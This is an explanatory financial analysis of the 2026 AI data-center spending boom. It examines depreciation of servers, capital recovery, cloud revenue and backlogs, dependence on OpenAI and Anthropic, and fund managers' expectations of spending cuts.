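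The companies reply that they can move older chips to lighter work. Training the most advanced models needs the newest hardware, but an older chip can run a smaller model or rank search results. Ashkenazi said Alphabet moves capacity wherever the company needs it and tries to keep its chips busy around the clock. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described a "fungible fleet" that the company can reassign between its cloud customers and its own products.

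AWS recently raised its prices for older Trainium chips, which supports the companies' view that old chips can keep their value. But prices rose because customers can't get enough new chips, and they could fall quickly once supply catches up. The increase is also weak evidence of what chips will be worth in the last years of a six-year life, since those bought in 2023, at the start of the AI boom, won't be six years old until 2029.

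Amazon's decisions give some support to the critics. The company, which rents out the most computing power, has concluded that AI is making some of its equipment obsolete sooner. Besides shortening the life of some servers, it retired some equipment early. The early retirements added $920 million of depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. That was less than 1% of the original cost of the servers and networking equipment Amazon owned at the time, and the retired machines may not have been AI servers.

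Whether the spending reduces profits may depend on electricity as much as on chips. A company with spare power can keep an old chip running as long as it earns more than it costs to operate, and a shortage of chips lengthens its useful life. At a site with no spare power, the old chip takes up electricity that a newer one could use to do far more work. Replacing it may then make sense even while it is profitable, so a shortage of power shortens its useful life.

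A four-year life for everything is probably too pessimistic, because the equipment also includes ordinary processors and networking gear, which lose value more slowly. If half of Alphabet's equipment lasted four years and the other half six, the yearly charge from its latest quarter would be $7.7 billion, 22% more than under its current estimate.

### Earnings per share or free cash flow

Investors disagree about which measure of the spending to focus on. JPMorgan's Mark Schilsky, whom Ehsan quotes, thinks investors put earnings per share first, while Fridson (2026), in *AI could end Wall Street's EPS obsession*, sees them moving towards cash flow as a more tangible result.

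The same purchase can affect earnings and free cash flow very differently. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 5.55%, the rate on Microsoft's new ten-year bonds, and buys servers that last six years. Before tax, the purchase reduces first-year earnings by about $22 million ($16.7 million of depreciation and $5.6 million of interest) and free cash flow by $106 million. In the second year, it reduces earnings by the same amount, but free cash flow by only the $5.6 million of interest.

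Free cash flow can make a company that is building quickly look weak, even if its projects turn out to be very profitable. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy made a similar point when he told analysts that spreading the spending over 25 years would be more convenient, but that Amazon would miss the opportunity. Earnings per share has the opposite weakness, because it can keep rising for several years before it reflects the full cost, and by then the company has already spent the money.

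Earnings per share can also change for reasons that have little to do with data centers, because it includes gains and losses on a company's investments in other companies. Alphabet's earnings per share fell from $2.87 to $2.12 in the latest quarter, even though its operating income rose 30%, because it lost $8.7 billion on investments after gaining $10.7 billion a year earlier. Amazon earned $5.75 a share in the second quarter and $1.89 in the third. The second-quarter figure included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income, mainly from its investments in the AI developer Anthropic.

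Free cash flow is distorted too, partly by taxes. A law signed in July 2025 again lets American companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment from their taxable income immediately, while their published accounts still spread it over years. Amazon recorded $19.1 billion of income tax for 2025 but paid only $8.3 billion in cash, according to *Income Taxes*, a note in its annual accounts. The law also allows immediate deductions for research, so equipment doesn't explain the whole difference. Part of the saving is only a delay. A company that deducts the full cost of a server immediately can't deduct any of it later, so its tax payments will catch up if its purchases stop growing.

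Operating income is more useful than earnings per share for judging the data centers, because it includes depreciation and leaves out gains on investments. It still has to be read alongside free cash flow, since Amazon's record margin doesn't show how much depreciation the company will have to subtract later.

### Depreciation in 2027 and 2028

The five companies' purchases for 2026 should total about $800 billion, based on their spending to September and forecasts for the rest of the year. If all five split their purchases between equipment and buildings as Alphabet does, and depreciate equipment over 6 years and buildings over 25, the purchases would eventually add $98 billion a year to depreciation.

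The timing depends on when the assets enter service. The table assumes that four fifths enter service as soon as the companies pay for them and the rest a year later, in line with the growth of Amazon's construction in progress. The figures for 2026 are low because the companies made much of that year's purchases in the second half.

| Assumed life of servers and networking | 2026 ($ billion) | 2027 ($ billion) | 2028 ($ billion) |
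|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 35 | 88 | 98 |
| 5 years | 41 | 104 | 115 |
| 4 years | 51 | 127 | 141 |

If the equipment is depreciated over six years, the purchases made in 2026 would add $53 billion more to costs in 2027 than in 2026. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft alone had about $115 billion of operating income in the latest quarter, or $460 billion at an annual rate, up roughly a third from a year earlier. If growth continued at close to that pace, they could absorb the increase in costs and still report higher profits.

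Fitzgerald thinks that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027. On the same assumptions, this would also add about $49 billion of depreciation that year and $110 billion in 2028. Depreciation on purchases from 2026 and 2027 would then total $208 billion in 2028, which is $173 billion more than in 2026. Older servers reaching the end of their useful lives would offset little of this increase, because the five companies spent only $131 billion in 2021 and $159 billion in 2022. If servers and networking equipment lasted four years instead of six, the 2028 total would be about $300 billion.

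## The revenue that has to repay it

Revenue that only covers depreciation gives a company its money back. Lenders and shareholders also expect a return for waiting and taking a risk, so the data centers have to earn more than they cost.

### What one quarter's purchases must earn

The capital recovery formula gives the cash that an investment has to produce each year. Banks use the same formula to set the payments on a mortgage:

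yearly cash needed = K × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

K is the amount spent, r is the yearly return and n is the number of years the asset earns money. Take the five companies' $230.4 billion and a return of 10%. Suppose that 65% went on servers and networking that last 6 years, and 35% on buildings that last 25:

- Servers and networking: $149.8 billion × 0.230 = $34.4 billion a year
- Buildings: $80.6 billion × 0.110 = $8.9 billion a year

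One quarter's purchases therefore have to bring in about $43 billion a year after running costs. If the servers last only four years, that rises to about $56 billion.

| Yearly return | Servers last 6 years ($ billion a year) | Servers last 4 years ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (money back only) | 28 | 41 |
| 10% | 43 | 56 |
| 15% | 52 | 65 |

Revenue has to exceed the cash needed to repay the investment, because some of it pays for electricity, staff and other running costs. At AWS, costs other than depreciation were 43% of sales in early 2026, which left 57 cents of each dollar for repayment. At that rate, $43 billion of cash requires about $76 billion of yearly revenue, and $56 billion requires about $98 billion. Every $100 billion of purchases therefore needs about $33 billion of revenue a year, or $43 billion with four-year servers.

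These figures are only illustrative. They exclude taxes and resale value, and they assume everything starts earning immediately. If the equipment waits a year for a building or a grid connection, the yearly requirement rises by a tenth. Some of the spending isn't for AI, and some went to replacing old servers. The replacements only have to preserve revenue the companies already earn.

### Cloud revenue and profit

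Four of the companies rent out much of what they build, and their cloud businesses are growing fast. The Azure figure below comes from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and the Oracle figure comes from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026).

| Cloud business | Latest quarter ($ billion) | Growth over a year | Increase ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
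| AWS | 46.0 | +39% | 13.0 |
| Azure | 33.2 | +48% | 10.8 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | +103% | 15.6 |
| Oracle cloud infrastructure | 7.4 | +121% | 4.0 |
| Total | 117.3 | +59% | 43.4 |

Together, the four businesses now take in about $174 billion a year more than they did twelve months ago. They don't include quite the same products. Google Cloud, for example, includes office software, which Microsoft reports outside Azure.

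The equipment bought in 2025 seems to be earning enough so far to repay its cost. AWS spent about $97 billion on capital that year, which has to earn $18 billion a year by the formula. According to Amazon, AWS's operating income rose from $11.4 billion to $17.8 billion in the latest quarter, or by about $26 billion at an annual rate. Alphabet spent $91.5 billion in 2025 and has to earn about $17 billion a year from it. Google Cloud's operating income has risen by $30 billion at an annual rate, not counting any benefit to Google's search engine.

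This comparison is rough, with errors in both directions. Equipment bought in early 2026 also contributed to the growth, and a shortage of computing power has helped the companies keep prices up. But operating income is measured after depreciation, while the formula uses cash before depreciation, so the companies' position is better than these figures suggest.

The harder question is about the purchases of 2026, which are roughly twice as large and have only begun to earn anything.

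### Contracts the companies have yet to fulfill

A company's backlog, formally its remaining performance obligation, is contracted revenue it has not yet booked. AWS's backlog is $578 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, according to 鲍. Microsoft's is $677 billion, up 73% (Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*), and Oracle's is $664 billion. Excluding Google Cloud's contracts, these total $1.92 trillion, more than eight times what the five companies spent in the quarter.

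Much of the revenue will take years to arrive. In July, Microsoft expected to book roughly 30% of its backlog, or about $200 billion, as revenue within twelve months. Oracle expects to book about half of its backlog within 36 months, according to 龙, which would average $111 billion a year. For comparison, Oracle forecasts total revenue of at least $90 billion this fiscal year. It signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the latest quarter, but they will not bring in revenue until fiscal 2028 or later.

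A backlog is also an imperfect guide to AI demand. Microsoft's backlog covers all its commercial contracts, including subscriptions to office software. It stood at $678 billion at the end of June and has stopped growing for the moment, because new contracts in the latest quarter did little more than replace the revenue Microsoft booked.

The larger weakness is that a contract is worth only as much as the customer's ability to pay.

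### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are among the largest buyers of computing power in the world.

Microsoft's July figures imply that OpenAI makes up at least $217 billion, or about a third, of Microsoft's $678 billion backlog. The backlog had grown 84% over the year, from about $368 billion, but only 25% excluding OpenAI. Even if other customers had accounted for all of the earlier $368 billion, 25% growth would have brought their total to $461 billion, so at least the rest must be OpenAI's.

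Oracle depends more heavily on OpenAI. A single OpenAI contract accounts for nearly half of Oracle's backlog, or roughly $300 billion, according to CBINEWS's *Oracle云基础设施业务激增121%，驱动业绩超预期* (2026). Oracle's backlog from other customers has more than doubled in a year, but this reduces the risk only gradually.

OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Oracle total more than $500 billion, over a quarter of the $1.92 trillion. The true share is higher because AWS also has contracts with OpenAI, including one signed during the quarter. Jassy describes AWS's backlog as diversified, but Amazon does not break it down by customer.

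OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the latest quarter, about 11% of its revenue. Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) reports this figure from Microsoft's quarterly filing. It includes Microsoft's share of OpenAI's own revenue as well as payments for computing. In the fiscal year to June, the total was $24.1 billion, an average of about $6 billion a quarter, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026).

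Microsoft said in July that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the past fiscal year came from customers other than the developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. But Corden (2026) reports that "around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends entirely on OpenAI.

Both can be right, because most of Microsoft's cloud revenue has little to do with AI. 界面's *微软最新披露显示其AI业务收入主要来自OpenAI* (2026) compares the $24.1 billion with the $37 billion a year that Microsoft's AI business was bringing in by the end of March, which gives OpenAI a 65% share. But this compares a full year's sales with a yearly rate at one moment. The AI business was growing, so its actual revenue for the year may have been nearer $34 billion, and OpenAI's share nearer 70%. Both estimates also assume that everything OpenAI pays counts as AI revenue. A share of about two thirds is more informative than Microsoft's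 90% for judging the data centers, because most of the new building is for AI.

### Whether the two AI developers can pay

OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion at the end of September, up from $6 billion in June, dasTECHNO reports. That is about 66 days of sales at the latest quarter's pace. Large business customers often take that long to pay, so the debt alone is not a sign of trouble.

The size of OpenAI's commitments is more worrying. If it kept paying Microsoft $40 billion a year, it would need more than five years to pay for its share of Microsoft's backlog, and it also has to pay for its Oracle contract. OpenAI can meet all these contracts only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep giving it money.

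Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to its November 2 securities filing, which Fortune reported. The filing also showed an operating loss of $567 million, which the company blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, and a net loss of $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge on convertible notes. Anthropic had about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure.

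Anthropic's operating loss is small for a company growing at this rate, with revenue covering about 97% of operating costs. But its commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Spread evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, while Anthropic currently takes in $68 billion a year and has other costs to meet.

Anthropic would have to grow several times larger to cover that comfortably. Its revenue rose about 47% from the second quarter to the third, and another quarter of growth at that rate would bring it to $100 billion a year. But revenue had grown 144% the quarter before, so growth is slowing quickly.

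Competition could hurt both developers. CBINEWS reports that cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are putting pressure on the two developers' prices, and that Anthropic's rise weakened confidence in OpenAI over the summer. Jassy expects six to eight frontier models of similar quality within two or three years. That would suit AWS, which sells access to models from many developers, but any one developer would find it harder to charge enough to pay for its computing.

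If Anthropic takes customers from OpenAI, their demand for computing moves too, perhaps from Microsoft and Oracle to the companies that serve Anthropic. The five companies as a group are therefore less exposed to a failure at OpenAI than Oracle is alone, but all of them are exposed to a general fall in what people will pay for AI.

### When cloud companies fund their own customers

Several of the cloud companies own stakes in the AI developers that rent their servers. Critics call these deals circular because the money a cloud company invests can come back to it as revenue.

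Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in an AI developer, and the developer spends it all on that company's servers. The cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and, at AWS's current margin, about $3.9 billion of operating income. Its free cash flow improves too, because the calculation subtracts purchases of equipment but not purchases of shares. But no money has come in from outside, so the company has in effect swapped computing for a stake in the developer. Whether that was a good trade depends on what the stake turns out to be worth.

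The revenue from such a deal is real in the accounting sense, because the company does provide the computing, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a payment from a bank or a retailer.

Changes in the value of these stakes also affect profits directly. Amazon's net income fell slightly in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic. Microsoft's net income rose 32%, or 18% excluding its OpenAI investments. Those investments cost it $3.1 billion in the 2025 quarter and added $0.2 billion in the latest one. Microsoft also made $3.2 billion on a stake in Anthropic between April and June. These gains and losses don't affect the cloud profits above.

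It is hard to establish how much of the revenue is the big technology companies' own money coming back to them, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that it is less than critics fear. A developer that relied mainly on its investors' money would have operating costs far above its revenue, and Anthropic's exceed its revenue by only 3%. Some of that revenue may come from the big technology companies. Microsoft, for instance, offers Anthropic's models, among others, in its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot, but it charges programmers and their employers for the service.

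The companies also buy from each other. Amazon's list of new AWS agreements includes Meta and Oracle as well as OpenAI. When Meta rents servers from AWS, Amazon's revenue is Meta's cost, so the group as a whole is no nearer to repaying its spending. In the long run, the repayment has to come from ordinary businesses and consumers.

### What corporate buyers expect

PYMNTS surveyed 180 senior technology executives at some of those businesses in May, June and July 2026, all at American companies with at least $1 billion in yearly revenue. Sixty worked at firms that make or sell goods, 60 at service firms such as banks and hospitals, and 60 at technology firms.

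Most of them already buy AI from the companies doing the building. Of the 180, 68% use Google's Gemini models, 51% use Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and 36% use Amazon's Bedrock, which offers models from several developers. Half use at least two of the three, and 16 firms use none. Separately, 29% run Meta's Llama models.

The executives' plans and their experience of returns were as follows:

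| Answer | Share of the 180 |
|---|---|
| Expect a larger AI budget over the next 12 months | 73% |
| Expect the same budget | 27% |
| Expect a smaller budget | 0% |
| Call the return on the past 12 months' AI spending positive | 96% |
| Say their AI investments already deliver a return on investment | 19% |

The last two answers look contradictory, but PYMNTS asked the questions separately, and the executives may have understood them differently. A company can count this year's savings from an AI tool as a positive return and still be years from recovering what it spent on software, staff and reorganization.

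The 19% is about 34 firms, most of them in technology. About 30 of the 60 technology firms said that they already had a return on investment, which leaves only a handful among the other 120 firms. Most of the goods and service firms expect to wait at least three years, and most are raising their budgets anyway.

PYMNTS concludes that the customer base is in place. Its survey supports the view that large companies were not planning to cut their AI budgets. If the 180 companies were a random sample, finding none that planned cuts would be consistent with at most about 2% of such companies planning them. The survey is weaker evidence that their spending will be large enough to repay the investment. It does not show how much budgets will rise, and an AI budget pays for consultants and employees as well as cloud computing. Firms that use several suppliers can also switch between them if prices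 differ.

The executives answered the survey before the autumn sell-off in technology shares, which may have made some boards more cautious. The survey also leaves out small firms and the AI developers, whose contracts make up much of the backlog. A company like OpenAI could cut its orders even if all 180 respondents kept to their plans.

The long wait for returns is the most awkward finding for the builders. A customer that expects no return for three years is paying because it is confident one will come, and by then a server bought today will be halfway through a six-year life.

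### Meta's return

Meta has few cloud customers, so its own products have to earn back what it spends. It paid about $34 billion for property and equipment in the latest quarter. A year of spending at that pace would have to generate about $26 billion a year after running costs, or $33 billion if the servers last four years. Meta plans to spend considerably more in the coming quarter.

Advertising is Meta's established way to earn revenue from AI. Better AI can choose ads that people are more likely to click on and keep people on Facebook and Instagram for longer. Revenue grew 26% in the third quarter, which is consistent with these effects, but outsiders can't tell how much of the growth came from new servers and how much from a larger audience or higher demand for ads. Operating profit still fell, so any revenue the servers added did not cover the rise in Meta's total costs.

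Meta's newer route to revenue is Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users. Meta told investors that Muse is very "compute-intensive" to run, according to Fitzgerald. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says this will make it profitable "once the revenue lines are at scale".

A tenfold improvement cuts the cost of each task by 90%, but the total bill stays the same if people use Muse ten times as much. Meta then needs each user to bring in more than the remaining cost. Raising $26 billion in a year would take about 108 million people paying $20 a month, before the cost of serving them. Advertising or a commission on purchases could raise some of it instead. Meta's investors have much less information than Amazon's or Microsoft's, because the new business has no backlog and no separate profit figure.

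### Amazon's case for spending more

Jassy has made the most specific forecast of any of the companies' leaders. He expects AWS's revenue to grow more than 40% in 2027 and again in 2028, and to reach $1 trillion a year within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion from today's annual rate of $184 billion would take growth of 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten.

The formula can show whether 40% would be enough. AWS's capital spending was $51.1 billion in the latest quarter, or about $204 billion a year:

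| | Servers last 6 years | Servers last 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Extra yearly revenue needed | $67 billion | $87 billion |
| Growth needed from $184 billion | 37% | 47% |

Growth of 40% would add about $74 billion. If servers last six years, that would cover a year of spending at the current pace, with a little to spare. Amazon estimates that its servers last five to six years. At five years, about $75 billion would be needed, slightly more than the forecast growth would bring in. At four years, 40% growth would fall well short.

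Amazon plans to spend more in 2027, which would raise the revenue it needs. But a second year of 40% growth would start from a larger base and add another $103 billion in revenue, enough to repay about $313 billion of spending. AWS could therefore increase its capital spending by around half and still earn 10%, if the forecast holds and the servers last six years.

There are decent reasons to take the forecast seriously. AWS's growth has sped up for six quarters in a row. Fortune 500 companies spend nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as they did a year ago, and the number of tokens it processes has risen almost seventeenfold. Inference, or running finished models for users, now brings in more than half of AWS's AI revenue. This is healthier than relying on training, because AI developers pay for training in the hope of future customers, while inference mostly happens when someone is already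 using a product.

Microsoft reports that the number of Copilot customers paying by usage, on top of or instead of a fixed price per employee, grew more than 75% in the quarter (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*). Usage-based pricing lets revenue rise as customers use more computing, but it also makes it easier for them to cut back.

Some of Jassy's other arguments are less convincing. He says that about 85% of the world's IT spending still goes to equipment on companies' own premises, and that much of it will move to the cloud. But he expects that to take 10 to 20 years, so it can explain only a small part of 40% growth in the next two years. He also says that AWS's returns do not depend on scarcity, but nobody can test that until the shortage ends.

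### The argument that the companies are building too much

Many fund managers think the companies are over-investing. That view will be right if supply catches up with demand while the companies are still building for a shortage, even if AI is useful and has real customers.

The five companies will probably spend about $800 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald thinks that the four largest will spend $1 trillion in 2027. Repaying both years' purchases would take about $590 billion of yearly revenue. Amazon's non-cloud businesses and Meta accounted for about 27% of the latest quarter's purchases. If they earn the same share of the required revenue, the four cloud businesses have to earn the remaining $435 billion.

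Their revenue is now about $469 billion a year. Adding $435 billion within two years would require growth of 39% a year, or 48% if servers last four years. The four grew 59% over the past year, so this is demanding but plausible. The required growth is probably somewhat overstated, because part of the equipment bought in 2026 is already generating revenue, and Google and Microsoft use some of their servers for search, advertising and office software. But growth rates usually fall as a business gets larger, and this calculation leaves out everything the companies will buy in 2028.

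Prices are the weakest point in the case for repayment. If a dollar of cloud revenue carries 43 cents of running costs, 57 cents is left to repay the investment. If supply then catches up with demand and prices fall by 20%, the company collects 80 cents for the same computing but still pays the 43. That leaves 37 cents, a fall of 35%, and the company would have to sell about 54% more computing than planned to make up for it. All five companies are expanding at once, so a surplus would probably affect them all together.

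So far, GPU prices are evidence against the over-investment argument. Oracle says that every GPU contract due for renewal in its latest quarter went for 20% more, though most of those chips were at least four years old, and that customers were using 97.9% of its GPUs. The higher prices for old chips also count against the four-year assumption in the tables above. But the over-investment argument will be tested only after the shortage ends.

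Better software could end it sooner than the builders expect. Microsoft reported in July that its own smaller models had cut GPU costs by 89% in part of its Dynamics 365 business software and by up to 84% in PowerPoint. To keep the same number of chips busy, usage has to grow more than sixfold after an 84% saving and ninefold after an 89% saving. Bedrock's seventeenfold growth in tokens shows that usage can rise this fast. It is less clear that usage will rise this fast in ordinary office software, where people need only a limited number of slides.

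The two sides also disagree about how much to rely on the backlog. The companies take $1.92 trillion of signed contracts to mean that they are building to order. Rebecca Wettemann, an analyst at the research firm Valoir, told CBINEWS that investors have good reason to worry about Oracle's debt and cash flow, and that Oracle has to convince them the demand for its data centers is real. She also called the backlog figures strong and saw Oracle's high GPU use as a sign that it was turning contracts into revenue.

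The contracts protect the companies against a mild slowdown, in which customers would rather pay than break an agreement. They offer much less protection if a large AI developer runs out of money, because the cloud company would have to find new tenants for its servers while other companies were trying to do the same. Microsoft could absorb the loss of a customer that brings in 11% of its revenue. Oracle would have a much harder time, because nearly half its backlog is in one contract and its bonds already cost it 8%, although its customers have paid for some of the equipment in advance.

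## What fund managers expect

Four of the five companies now spend more than their operations bring in, so they depend on investors to buy their bonds and shares. Bank of America has questioned professional investors since 1998 in its monthly Global Fund Manager Survey. 169 managers with $461 billion in assets answered the November 2026 edition between the 6th and 12th of that month.

EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (2026) also gives a larger count for the whole survey, 193 managers with $526 billion. The extra managers probably answered only regional questions. By either count, the panel owns a small part of the market, since $461 billion is about 13% of Alphabet's value alone.

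### The answers in November

A narrow majority of fund managers expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. John (2026), writing for Reuters, and Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026) report the main changes from October.

| Answer | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Expect a hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months | 30% | 52% |
| Net overweight in technology shares | 37% | 12% |
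| Net overweight in shares generally | 44% | 41% |
| Name an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk | 23% | 34% |
| Cash as a share of assets | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The net overweight is the share of managers who hold more of a sector than their benchmark index does, minus the share who hold less. If 40 managers in 100 hold more technology shares than the index and 28 hold fewer, the net overweight is 12%. 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) points out that the 25-point fall, the largest in a month since June 2006, does not mean that managers sold two thirds of their technology shares.

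A record net 38% of managers said that companies invest too much, which means that at least 38% hold that view. EconoTimes describes it as a view about AI, but the question seems to cover companies in general.

Among managers, 42% wanted companies to use their cash to strengthen balance sheets, while 33% preferred payments to shareholders. Only 16% wanted more capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). The five companies have been doing nearly the opposite, borrowing heavily and cutting share buybacks.

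A tail risk is an unlikely event that would do great damage. Managers named an AI bubble most often, followed by a credit event at a hyperscaler, such as a default, which 31% named. If each manager picked one risk, about two thirds picked one of these two. A disorderly rise in bond yields had been the top worry in September and October, but its share fell from over 30% to 13%. When the bank asked where a credit event was most likely to start, 38% chose hyperscaler bonds and 30% chose private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks).

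Even so, only 3% predicted a recession. The five companies' purchases equal 2.8% of US GDP, so a deep cut by all of them would visibly harm the economy. Most of the managers who expect a cut therefore probably expect a small one, or a cut at a single company. The managers surveyed also did not move into cash. Asked which assets would do best in 2027, 36% chose shares outside the United States and 24% chose American shares.

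### What managers expected in the summer

Three months earlier, in the August survey, 71% of managers thought no hyperscaler would announce a cut in capital spending that year and 21% thought one would, according to Jones (2026), in *Investors shrug off AI fears and turn bullish in August*. In July, 61% had expected none.

The August question had a different deadline. According to 许 in *美银全球基金经理调查：债市失控已升至第二大尾部风险，仅次于AI泡沫*, it asked about cuts announced in 2026, which left about four and a half months. The November question runs to mid-May 2027. That period includes two rounds of results, one in late January, when most of the companies report and usually give their first full forecasts for the new year, and another in late April. A manager who expected a cut in January would have answered "no" in August and "yes" in November without changing their mind.

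The longer deadline could explain much of the rise from 21% in August to 30% in October, but not the rise to 52% in November, because the October and November figures both refer to the next six months.

Michael Hartnett, the bank's chief investment strategist, summed up the July consensus as "no landing, no hike, no cut, no sweep". Managers expected the economy to keep growing, the Federal Reserve to leave interest rates unchanged before the November midterm elections, the hyperscalers to keep spending, and the Democrats not to win both houses of Congress.

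Fund managers already had doubts about how companies were paying for the boom. In August a net 19% said companies had borrowed too much, up from 7% in July, and 38% named hyperscaler capital spending as the most likely source of a systemic credit event. The same share named hyperscaler bonds in November. The survey option seems to have changed slightly, but the worry about credit clearly predates the sell-off. Even so, managers held the shares until the autumn.

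### The October results, the election and the sell-off

Fund managers were still adding to their technology holdings in the October survey, conducted from October 2 to 8. Their net overweight rose from 30% to 37%, the highest since August 2020, according to 金融界. In the survey, 45% expected a bubble in 2027 and 42% did not.

Chip shares then fell sharply. By November 16, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index had lost 27% since early October, as 东方财富网 reports.

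The companies' results made matters worse. On October 28 Alphabet reported negative free cash flow and weaker growth than analysts had expected, and its shares fell sharply the next day, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates, but posts solid sales gains* (2026). Amazon's shares lost more than 6% in after-hours trading on October 29. Its sales were only about 0.1% below forecasts and its earnings per share about 4% below, while AWS had its fastest growth in nearly five years. Investors seem to have reacted to the retail business and a cautious holiday forecast, so Amazon's fall is weaker evidence than Alphabet's of worry about capital spending.

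Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) reports investors' fears that the Democrats' victory in the November 3 midterm elections would slow data-center construction, as well as worries about financing and returns. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months…* (2026).

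Bank of America began collecting answers the next day. The four largest companies had barely changed their plans for 2026 since July, and Amazon expected to spend more in 2027. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Faces Tougher Scrutiny of AI Spending After Selloff* (2026), published on November 9, found little sign that the companies would cut spending immediately. Much of the rise from 30% to 52% was therefore probably a reaction to share prices and the election.

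Lower share prices can lead companies to cut capital spending because raising money becomes more expensive. This is especially true of Oracle, which sold new shares at a discount in November.

Other investors moved in different directions. Third Point, a hedge fund, reduced its holdings in chipmakers, data-center companies and hyperscalers. Standard Chartered, a bank, had cut its position in chip shares in early October, but in the week before November 13 it took on some risk again and looked for bargains among large technology companies with strong balance sheets. Technology funds worldwide took in $2.62 billion in the week to November 11, while the managers were answering the survey. Those flows include money from many investors outside the panel, so they don't conflict with the survey's findings.

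### Why 52% is not a probability

The survey counts how many managers expect a cut but doesn't record how likely they think one is. If every manager's estimate of the chance fell from 55% to 45%, the share answering "yes" would drop from 100% to zero.

The count can therefore exaggerate a change of opinion. Suppose that managers' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and that each manager answers "yes" if their estimate is above 50%. An average estimate of 42% would then produce October's result, and an average of 51% would produce November's. The share answering "yes" would rise by 22 points, while the average estimate would rise by only nine. If managers disagreed more than this example assumes, the same survey results would imply a larger change in the average.

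Sampling error is the smaller problem. For a random sample of 169, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 169) = 0.075

The margin of error is plus or minus 7.5 percentage points, which gives a range of about 44% to 60%, so the survey isn't enough to show that most fund managers expect a cut. The rise since October is more certain. With 161 answers in October and 169 in November, the margin of error for the difference is about 10 points, less than half the rise.

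These formulas apply to random samples, but the bank surveys a panel, and the managers who reply may differ from those who don't. Many of them probably reply month after month, which makes changes over time more reliable than the level in any one month.

Fund managers can also question executives and sell shares, but they don't set the budgets. By contrast, when PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at Big Tech's customers over the summer, none expected a smaller AI budget.

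### At least one company

Even if 52% were a probability, the conditions for the event would be fairly easy to meet. Only one company would have to announce a cut, of any size, and the others could keep building. The question also doesn't define a cut, and Microsoft has already lowered its forecast for reasons unrelated to demand.

If each of n companies has the same chance p of announcing a cut, and their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one cut is:

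1 − (1 − p)^n

If five companies each had an independent 13% chance of cutting their spending, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.87^5, or 50%. Published counts of hyperscalers range from four to 21, so this chance also depends on how many companies a manager has in mind.

| Companies counted | Chance per company that makes at least one cut an even bet |
|---|---|
| 4 | 16% |
| 5 | 13% |
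| 11 | 6% |
| 21 | 3% |

In practice, the five companies are not equally likely to cut spending. If Oracle had a 40% chance of cutting and each of the other four had 5%, the chance of at least one cut would be 51%. Oracle accounted for about 12% of the five companies' purchases in the latest quarter, so a "yes" from a manager who is thinking of Oracle is weak evidence about the other 88%.

The companies' spending decisions are linked. The companies buy chips from the same suppliers, and several rent servers to the same AI developers. If OpenAI or Anthropic could not pay its bills, more than one cloud company would have a reason to cut spending.

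Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance of an AI slump, in which each company has a 70% chance of cutting. Without a slump, each has a chance of about 6.7%. The overall chance per company is still 13%, but the results for the group change:

| | Independent decisions | Possible shared slump | All cut together or not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one company cuts | 50% | 36% | 13% |
| Three or more companies cut | 2% | 9% | 13% |

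Correlation makes it less likely that at least one company will cut spending, because the cuts bunch together in the same bad outcome, but it makes a broad retreat several times more likely. The survey asks only about the first row, but the second matters more to a supplier such as Nvidia, which could cope with one customer's cut but would suffer badly if three cut at once.

While chips and power are scarce, a spending cut by one company may instead lead its rivals to spend more, because it frees supplies they want.

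### How well the survey has predicted

The panel has said for a year that companies are over-investing. In November 2025 a net 20% held this view, the first positive net figure in two decades, according to Fortune (2025). The figure reached 35% in February 2026, a record at the time, as the four largest companies planned to spend about $650 billion that year (Bloomberg's *BofA Survey Shows Investor Worry Over Capex Race At Record High* (2026)). The companies then raised their plans by at least $70 billion.

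Managers were giving an opinion about what companies should do, and they could still turn out to be right about the returns, even though their answers have a poor record as a forecast of spending. The 71% who in August expected no cut have been right so far, since the October results showed none.

The survey has a better reputation as a contrarian signal. When nearly all managers have already bought, few buyers remain to push prices higher, so extreme optimism can be a warning. In October, managers' technology holdings were at a six-year high just as chip shares began to fall, which fits this pattern closely. In August the bank suggested selling technology shares and buying consumer staples, which would have been sensible advice for the autumn.

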